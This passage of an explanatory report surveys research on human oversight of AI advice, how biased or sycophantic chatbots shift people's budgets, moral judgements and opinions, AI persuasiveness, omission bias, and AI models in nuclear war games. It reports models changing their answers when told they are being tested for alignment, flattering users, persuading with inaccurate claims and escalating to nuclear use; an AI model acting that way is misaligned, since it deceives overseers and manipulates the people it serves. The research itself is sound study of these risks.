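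Explanations take time to read, and a source helps only if the reviewer opens it. Feedback takes more work to provide, because somebody has to establish the right answer. This is feasible for marking and for many medical scans, but much harder for a strategic decision such as how deep to dredge a port.

### Training

Wilson, Sim and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening the résumés and the others take it afterwards. The test, which is similar to exercises employers use in unconscious bias training, measures how quickly a person links two ideas, such as a racial group and high status. Taking it first appeared to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job.

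The test takes only about five minutes, but the evidence for it is weak because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. It also addresses the reviewer's own stereotypes, and the researchers did not show that it made people less likely to follow a biased AI system, which was the larger problem in their experiment.

Training aimed specifically at AI errors might do better. Rigissa Megalokonomou and her two colleagues on the Greek experiment are developing a programme for teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, but have not yet reported results. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Such training would require realistic cases with known errors, and new cases whenever an update changes the system's mistakes.

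### Lighter workloads

Reviewers with more time would presumably catch more errors, but there is little direct evidence about how many more. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

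The study was about what reviewers need and did not compare heavy and light workloads. Kaya and Bogers found that longer deliberation was associated with fairer lists. This is consistent with the idea that giving people more time helps, but recruiters may also have deliberated longer over jobs where it was easier to be fair.

The time needed for careful checking is easier to estimate. The expert who checked the 60 essays from Michigan needed more than 13 hours, or at least 13 minutes per essay. The 354 students each handed in four drafts over the term, so checking every draft this carefully would have taken more than 300 hours, or about 28 hours per assistant. A university might be able to pay for those hours for two assignments, but an agency with 10,000 cases a day could check only a small sample this way.

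### Changing the interface

Improving the interface reviewers use costs less than hiring more staff. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports on eight tutors who spent three months reviewing students' conversations with a university AI assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not see whether their comments had any effect. The researchers made six changes to the interface. One was a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting. Another let them share cases with other tutors, which gave them a sense of community.

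The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and a new screen could not fix that because the lecturer updated the assistant with their comments only once. The study mainly examined how the tutors experienced the work. With eight tutors and no control group, it could not measure whether the changes helped them catch more errors. Bored reviewers presumably miss more errors, but this is an assumption.

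The Michigan system had a simpler safeguard. It left the feedback boxes empty, so an assistant had to insert the AI's suggestion deliberately, which took one click per comment. The researchers did not compare this with a version that filled in the boxes automatically, so nobody knows how much of the assistants' independence was due to the empty boxes.

Of these remedies, judging first has the best experimental support, but it is also among the most time-consuming. Giving reviewers sources they can check, or feedback on past decisions, also looks promising. An agency that can't judge every case twice could have reviewers judge a sample of cases independently and give them feedback on the results, though none of the experiments tested that combination.

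### When there is no right answer

Researchers can calculate c and f only if they can tell which outputs are wrong. In the Greek experiment, the fair mark for four correct answers out of five was 8. Some teachers objected to this way of thinking about marks in comments at the end of the survey. They mentioned illness, learning difficulties and abuse at home, and one asked how to mark a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who gave that child a higher mark than the answers deserved would be making an error by the study's measure, but might say that the child's safety matters more than an accurate mark.

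Discrimination raises a similar problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic system predicted applicants' performance correctly in about 91% of cases, compared with about 85% for the fair one. A reviewer who corrected the generic system's bias would sometimes have replaced a more accurate prediction with a less accurate one. Most people would still want her to correct it because they care about more than accuracy, and laws against discrimination support them. The child welfare staff also faced a trade-off, because a lower threshold for investigation finds more abuse but sends investigators to more innocent families.

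Researchers can count departures from a value of w as errors only if the council has adopted that value. Without such a policy, they can still measure how far AI advice moves people's choices, but not whether it moves them in the right direction.

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 choices between pairs of roads and overrides the AI in 48 of them. In 30 cases she switches to the road whose residents depend on it more, and in 18 to the busier road. A councillor who thinks the system neglects access counts the 30 as corrections and the 18 as mistakes, and concludes that the review is working. A colleague who thinks the system neglects commuters reverses those labels, with no error in arithmetic, and wants to abolish the review.

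## Whether AI advice changes the values people apply

Most proposals for leaving value choices to people assume that a councillor can hear an AI system's advice and still apply her own priorities. If that assumption is wrong, she may not notice, because she still casts the vote. Similarly, after an official has worked with a system for years, her idea of which recommendations to override may come partly from the system, even if she overrides 48 in 1,000 and looks independent.

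### How advice can settle a choice

Suppose a mayor has $10 million left to divide among four departments and asks an AI system for help. She makes the final decision, but the system can still shape or bypass her values in several ways:

- It selects the options. If it offers three ways to split the money among the departments, she may never consider keeping some in reserve.
- It frames them. It can describe police spending as protecting families or as money that schools will not get, and both descriptions are accurate.
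- It sets a default. If it fills in a proposed split, she will probably adjust those figures and not start again from nothing.
- It hides the weights, as the road-ranking software did.
- It agrees with her. If she mentions that she is worried about crime, it gives her better reasons to fund the police than she had before.

Missing options and hidden weights can stop the mayor's values from affecting the result without changing those values. The AI's framing and its agreement with her can change how much she cares about each department. Publishing the weights would do little about that change.

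A change of mind can be reasonable. The mayor may have learned something, or heard an argument that she would still accept after a week's thought. The worrying changes are those she would not accept if she knew how they came about.

### A budget and a biased chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) put 299 Americans in a situation close to the mayor's. The participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, acted as mayor and divided a city's remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant entered a split, sent it to a chatbot for feedback, exchanged at least three messages with it and then entered a final split. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to take a liberal position and others a conservative one, and left the rest neutral.

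Budget allocations changed most among people whose chatbot leaned against their own views. The figures are average changes in each department's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Department | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

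Both groups moved about 8.4% of the money between education and welfare on one side and public safety and veterans on the other, which would be $840,000 in the mayor's budget. They might have moved some of it after any conversation. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, the Democrats clearly changed their funding for education and veterans, and the Republicans clearly changed theirs for education and public safety. The remaining differences could be due to chance.

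Of the participants given a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, but they moved their money about as much as those who did not. This is weak evidence that noticing the bias doesn't protect people, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. People who said they knew more about AI than most may have been slightly less affected, but that result has the same weakness.

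Committing to an answer first helps reviewers resist wrong advice. Everyone in the budget experiment chose a split before the conversation, yet participants still shifted their splits afterwards. They might have shifted further if they hadn't committed first, but the experiment had no group that skipped that step, so it can't show whether they would have. The first split also recorded what each person wanted before the conversation, a record that a real mayor seldom has.

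The biased and neutral chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but differed in framing. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society. Participants also invited this influence, as 48% asked the chatbot how it would divide the money, while only 20% asked it for facts.

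Fisher and colleagues measured how people allocated the budget, which is only an indirect measure of their values. A Democrat who gave veterans more money might have come to care more about them, or to believe that veterans' services were short of funds. The experiment also used imaginary money and did not follow participants after the session. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the size of the shifts is weak evidence of how current systems would affect people.

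### Moral advice

Moral dilemmas test people's values more directly because they specify the facts. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. In a harsher version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path.

In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT, soon after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People who read its advice tended to follow it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

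Krügel and colleagues treat consistency as a basic requirement for a moral adviser, but a consistent adviser with millions of users would push them all in the same direction. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of consistent advice in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reason from moral rules, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and another to reason from consequences, favouring whatever brought the most well-being overall.

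To measure people's moral leanings, they used 20 dilemmas. In ten of them, a harmful act does more good than harm overall, so a rule against harm conflicts with concern for consequences. In the other ten, the harm brings too little benefit, so both approaches reject it. Let r be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the two approaches conflict, and s the share she rejects when they agree. The standard formulas are:

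Concern for consequences: U = s − r

Commitment to rules: D = r / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when the approaches agree, and four out of ten when they conflict, has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. A person who starts to accept more harm might care more about consequences or less about the rule. Researchers can distinguish these changes with the two scores, but not with a simple count of her answers.

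In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot and then gave their own judgement. The chatbot that reasoned from rules raised their commitment to rules and left their concern for consequences about the same. The other chatbot did the reverse. The two groups then differed by 0.90 standard deviations in commitment to rules and by 0.98 in concern for consequences. Two weeks later, when participants answered alone again, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

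Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. They may be right, but participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the answers they reached with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have been a better test of whether their values had changed.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, also asked about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned. Among people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot, a stronger commitment to rules went with less willingness to vote for any of the 11. The policies had little in common politically, and included abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and broader methods for interrogating terrorism suspects. The researchers argue that people who focus on rules avoid endorsing anything that might be wrong, which favours the status quo. The chatbot that reasoned from consequences had no such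 effect, perhaps because people who care about results can still disagree about what the results will be.

This link to policy is indirect. The researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not people's commitment to rules, so something else about rule-minded people may explain their votes. The experiment is better evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements than that it can change votes.

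Two other studies also found that moral judgements shifted after AI advice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgement of the trolley case after reading a counterargument written by AI, and 37% did so for the footbridge case. No group read counterarguments written by people, so the effect may not be specific to AI. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with AI advisers, also found moral judgements malleable. The cadets faced only one type of trade-off, and the study leaves open whether people who repeatedly received such advice would adopt an adviser's moral outlook as their own.

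### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Officials also use AI to write, and they may not think of a suggested sentence as advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant set up to argue that it is, and others used one set up to argue the opposite. The opinion in the assistant's suggestions affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

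*Reactive Writers* (2026) helps to explain how this happens. The positive assistant mostly suggested topics such as global connections and access to news, while the critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. Writers could reject any sentence, but they had already seen the topic it raised. Similarly, an official drafting the reasons for a budget could write a careful paragraph on cost and never discuss fairness, because the assistant keeps suggesting sentences about cost.

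A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied 2,582 people in two experiments. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

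Participants were also unaware that the biased AI assistant had shifted their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation.

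This is stronger evidence than the budget experiment's finding about people who noticed the bias, because here the researchers controlled who received a warning. It counts against rules that rely on awareness, such as the AI Act's provision on automation bias, because an official could be fully aware that her writing assistant favours one side and still move towards it.

### How persuasive newer models are

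Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than ordinary people, but by 2025 researchers were testing much better ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it in how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Both had more effect than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

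Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a chat unrelated to politics, the debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points, and AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than they did.

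The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

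If AI persuades people mainly with facts, it may be changing their beliefs about what a policy would do, not their values. That would be less worrying, since advice is meant to inform people, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants also could not tell them apart, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A councillor persuaded by 37 claims in 15 minutes has probably not checked many of them.

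In one part of the study, participants chose between keeping a £1 bonus and giving any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about another subject, participants gave an average of 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The sums were small, but people gave up their own money after a median conversation of ten minutes.

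Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

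These results suggest that a single conversation rarely changes anyone's values permanently. But a decision can remain in effect after the people who made it have changed their minds. For example, a port authority that votes to dredge the day after a persuasive briefing will not recover the money when its members return to their old view. The effect also wore off over months without contact, and an official who consults the same system every morning might never have such a break.

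In all these persuasion experiments, the AI was trying to persuade. A budgeting assistant normally has no instruction to persuade, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But the city's vendor could easily add one by adding hidden text to each message, as Fisher and colleagues did to bias their chatbots.

### Agreement and unexamined answers

AI can influence a value choice even when no one intends it to change the user's mind. Chatbots often flatter people and take their side, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict. The chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Yet users rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use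 it again.

This may be the hardest route to notice in a value-laden decision. A mayor who already favours funding the police and receives five good reasons to do so will feel that she has thought the matter through, whereas advice against her instincts would have given her a reason to examine it. She keeps her values and may hold them more firmly, but she has not weighed them against anyone else's. If nine council members each consult a chatbot that agrees with them, they could arrive at the meeting further apart than if they had not used it. The experiments on personal conflicts did not test this.

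People may also adopt an AI's answer without much thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, who call this "cognitive surrender". Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Accurate advice improved their results, but with faulty advice they did worse than with no AI. According to the review, consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

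Puzzles have right answers, so this is only indirect evidence about values. But participants could have checked the assistant's answer by working through the puzzle themselves. Someone who receives a recommended budget can't check it this way, so she may be even more likely to accept it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which appeared even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. In a hard choice of the kind Chang describes, people can reasonably remain undecided for a while. If AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know a fact, it might also make them less willing to admit that they are torn. A council that is torn has good reason to hold a debate, but it may not see the need if it has just received a confident recommendation.

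### AI in strategic planning

Strategic foresight is the practice of exploring several possible futures to make better decisions now. Governments and companies use it before they set goals, so whoever writes the scenarios has some control over which strategies anyone considers.

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, and two thirds of them used AI in their work. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that 69% of these users applied it to analysing trends, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to scanning for early signs of change. The experts came from the organisers' own networks, so the share of users in the whole profession may differ.

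Developing scenarios and scanning for change both involve selecting options. Some respondents worried that AI relies on English-language, Western and historical data, and that it has trouble identifying unlikely events and disruptions. A planner who can correct a weak scenario may still not notice that the system has left one out. AI can also help find such omissions, and some experts used it to look for blind spots in their own thinking. Only 27% of respondents who used AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

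Few experts let AI help decide what a project should be about. The survey found that it was "very rare" for experts to reach the most advanced level of use, in which AI tools support the whole process, including setting the research question.

*Artificial intelligence in strategic foresight* (2026), by René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt, compares two rounds of trend planning at Siemens Professional Education, the company's training arm. People did all the work in 2023, and AI helped in 2025. The organisation deliberately had staff set the project's scope without AI and select the sources before AI read anything.

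Practitioners rated the value of AI in each phase out of 5, giving it 4.2 for scanning, 3.8 for assessing, 3.7 for analysing, 3.4 for acting on the results and 1.9 for setting the scope. The low score for setting the scope fits the view that people should decide what a project is for, but nobody had used AI for that phase, so the score does not show that AI would have done it badly.

Other changes were easier to measure. Drafting a trend profile took about an hour and a quarter, down from three and a half hours. The team analysed 16 outside reports, up from three. Its long list of trends grew from 73 to 87, and its priority initiatives from four to eight. The process took as long as before because it follows the company's annual planning calendar. AI models and the business also changed in those two years, so AI may not explain every difference.

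In 2025 AI drafted possible initiatives early in the process, and the team then asked 57 experts to challenge them. In the earlier process, ideas for initiatives had come after the interviews. The experts could reject any proposal, and participants did not accept the AI's output as legitimate until people had debated it. But criticising a list is a different task from writing one, and the study did not test whether the experts would have suggested other initiatives if they had started without a list. A longer list did not make choosing easier, and one participant said that with more options everything starts to look relevant.

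Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, studied strategic decisions in a laboratory experiment on foresight and the mental pictures people form of a problem. Evidence from ministers, company boards and city planners at work is still missing. The experiments on values mostly used volunteers who faced imaginary dilemmas or small sums, had no colleagues to argue with and did not have to answer to voters. Those pressures might protect a council from a chatbot's influence, but they might also increase that influence, since a busy council has less time to think than a volunteer with one task. The Siemens case involved real planners, but it recorded hours, counts and ratings, not whether anyone's priorities had changed.

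A council could start collecting this evidence itself. Before the budget briefing, each member would write down how she would divide the money and why. Half of the members, chosen at random, would then receive a briefing prepared with AI, and the other half would receive one that staff wrote without AI. The clerk would compare both groups' answers with their votes, and ask every member the same questions again six months later. One council has too few members for a reliable result, so several dozen councils would have to run the same test and combine their records.

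## How AI and people compare on moral and strategic choices

An experiment with council briefings could show whether AI advice changed the votes, but not whether it improved them. To claim that either AI or people choose better, one needs a standard for judging the choices, and when a question has no correct answer, there are several possible standards.

### Standards for choices without a right answer

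Researchers have judged moral and strategic choices by four standards: whether the chooser gives the same answer when only irrelevant details change (consistency), whether the choice matches what the people affected want (fit), whether the reasons are good, and what happened afterwards (results). AI can do better than people on one standard and worse on another.

Suppose an official often has to choose between two possible roads. She picks the one most residents would prefer in 80% of cases, and her errors are random. If she faced the same choice on two different days, she would give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An AI system that always gives the same answer to the same choice, but picks the road residents prefer in only 60% of cases, is far more consistent and fits their values less well. Its written reasons might still be better than hers. Either one's choices could lead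 to better results, and nobody would know which for years.

Each standard can mislead. A person can be perfectly consistent by following an arbitrary rule, such as always repairing the road that comes first in the alphabet. Residents may want something unfair to a district that cannot outvote them. There are good reasons for repairing either road, so giving good reasons doesn't show that a choice is right. Results depend partly on luck, and someone has to decide which results count, which is much the same problem as choosing w.

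Consistency is the easiest to test because, as with noise, researchers can measure it without knowing the right answer. Inconsistency also limits fit. Suppose researchers give a system each choice between two options in two equivalent wordings, and the system switches options in a share k of the choices. When it switches, only one of its two answers can match the residents' preferred option, so its average fit across both wordings is at most 1 − k/2. A system that switches in half of its choices can therefore fit anyone's values at most 75% of the time. A system that never switches could have any level of fit, from 0% to 100%.

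### Readers' ratings of moral advice

Readers rate moral advice mainly by its reasons. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and by students rather than ethicists. The participants weren't told which were which, and they rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness.

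In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues gave GPT-4o letters from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Readers in these tests may partly have been rating the prose. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that polished language may affect how intelligent a model seems. In healthcare, people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical advice also depends on how intelligent the agent seems, and the agent's voice alone can influence that impression.

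Even an AI system that matched an ethicist perfectly would not settle what is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated the possible responses against four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and picked the one she thought was right. The program predicted what she would advise in new cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, although medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and ethical frameworks. A hospital that followed the program would have adopted one ethicist's weighting of the duties.

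The ratings support using AI to set out the arguments for each option, but they give little reason to let it choose between them. Appiah's readers may also admire his advice without having to follow it.

### Inaction and wording

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models had a stronger omission bias, or tendency to favour inaction, than people did. The models' answers also changed when the researchers reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before.

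*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for omission bias with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend is ready to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. If a model advises the driver to do nothing in both versions, the deer lives in the first and dies in the second. The advice therefore reflects a preference for inaction rather than a view on whether the deer should be killed. A model that advises intervening both times shows action bias.

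The table shows results for six of the 13 models. The last column applies the formula 1 − k/2.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times | Highest possible fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% | 92% |
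| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% | 86% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has little omission bias, but it is less consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it so often recommends action both times. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in three model families, and the larger model had less omission bias in each.

These dilemmas were harder than most because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different ethical theories. Across the eight models in the main test, omission bias averaged 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the wider pool. The researchers did not give the dilemmas to people, so the study cannot show whether newer models are still more biased than people.

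When models reasoned step by step before answering, their average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, although their action bias rose from 6% to 14%. When they gave a provisional answer and then argued against it, their omission bias rose to 40%. People resist wrong AI advice better if they commit to an answer first, but committing early may make a model's bias worse.

A city may have a repair plan that will go ahead unless somebody stops it. If an official asks a chatbot whether to stop the plan, omission bias favours letting it go ahead, whoever drew it up. She can check for this by also asking whether the city should adopt the same plan from scratch, and seeing whether the advice changes.

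*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested how wording affects ten recent models' answers to 20 dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. The models ran in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they did. In every configuration, at least one irrelevant feature affected the answers, such as the order of the options or the word "yes". GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, passed the usual check of swapping "approve" for "oppose", but it still leaned towards the affirmative answer when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

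The effects were largest when a model's own ratings of the two options were nearly equal, which is when a council would most want advice. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and used separate models to record which option each had chosen. Two recording models agreed in 99.3% of cases and never recorded opposite choices for the same decision. A council that consults a chatbot should therefore ask for a written recommendation rather than a yes or no.

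A model may give consistent advice that still doesn't match what residents value. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave models dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and varied with the language of the prompt. Two officials in a bilingual city could therefore get different advice about the same road if they asked in different languages.

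People are inconsistent too, as their offers to save migrating birds showed, so inconsistency alone does not disqualify AI from setting goals. A council can at least adopt a weight in public and stick to it, and a chatbot can help by pointing out decisions that depart from it.

### War games

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five AI models make decisions for imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated conflicts at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

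In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had models and national-security experts play a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers simulated a discussion between players or asked directly for a team's decision. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. The study's results depended on the model and the set-up, although other papers have summarised it as showing that AI is more aggressive than experts.

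In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Eight of the available moves were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them, even when losing.

In games against other models, Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole reversal.

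The ranking also depends on what counts as a good result. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in the games without a deadline, where it kept losing, but it used them in every game with a deadline and mostly won. Someone who cared more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning would prefer how it played without a deadline. No people played, so the games cannot show whether human leaders would have been more restrained.

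*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable AI models' strategic choices are by putting 151 scenarios, with variations, to eight models and repeating each question five times. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72%. It also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

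Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could come from prejudice or from a reasonable reading of how the two countries behave, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, partly because experts disagree so much that a wide range of them would have been needed. They also mention *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

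The models' choices also depended on the options they were given. On arms control, they could originally only cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions, a preference the original options had hidden.

### Weights that change during a test

An auditor could try to work out how much weight a chatbot gives each factor in a decision by varying the facts in a question. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did this with 20 current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set the forecasts for success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost to either high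 or low, and tested every model on all 32 combinations.

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment, adding one sentence to tell the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without the sentence, but with it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings. This shift occurred mainly because success and domestic support mattered less; there was no clear sign that civilian victims mattered more overall.

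The extra sentence was unusually blunt, and an auditor could leave it out. But other signs of an audit might change the chatbot's answers, and the auditor would then measure weights that the chatbot does not apply in ordinary use. This is another reason for a council to choose w itself and apply it with a formula.

### Business strategies

Companies usually have a clearer goal than governments, which makes their strategies easier to compare. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), Anil Doshi and colleagues asked AI models and human experts to rank business plans, with 60 plans in each of two studies. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from several models and prompts, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

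Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim found in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) that AI models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. They used data from a start-up accelerator and a competition.

Agreement with expert investors is a limited standard, because investors often misjudge start-ups. Agreement with students is an even weaker one. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in crisis exercises at US universities. Depending on the model, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Agreement was highest in a wildfire exercise. Low agreement could mean that the models chose badly, that the students did, or that several choices were reasonable.

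These studies suggest that a company could use AI to screen a long list of plans, preferably by combining several evaluations. The studies assume that everyone wants the business to succeed. A board that has to choose between higher profits and keeping a factory open must first decide how much the jobs matter.

### Forecasting the consequences

Strategic decisions also depend on forecasts, which people can check once the events have happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

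Some professionals still did better than any single bot, taking the top four places and six of the top ten in an individual ranking. Choosing the right bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A city that bought an average forecasting bot would not get results like those of the top ten.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also supports this conclusion. It compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus contest, in which people and bots forecast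 the same questions at the same time.

Questions in forecasting contests usually have an answer within months. A port deciding how deep to dredge needs to know what ships to expect over several decades, and neither people nor AI systems have much of a record on questions like that.

Still, the case for relying on AI is strongest in forecasting. The city could have staff and AI systems predict next year's traffic on each road, compare both predictions with the actual counts, and give more weight to whichever had been more accurate. But even with perfect forecasts, the council would have to set w.

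### When judges override an algorithm

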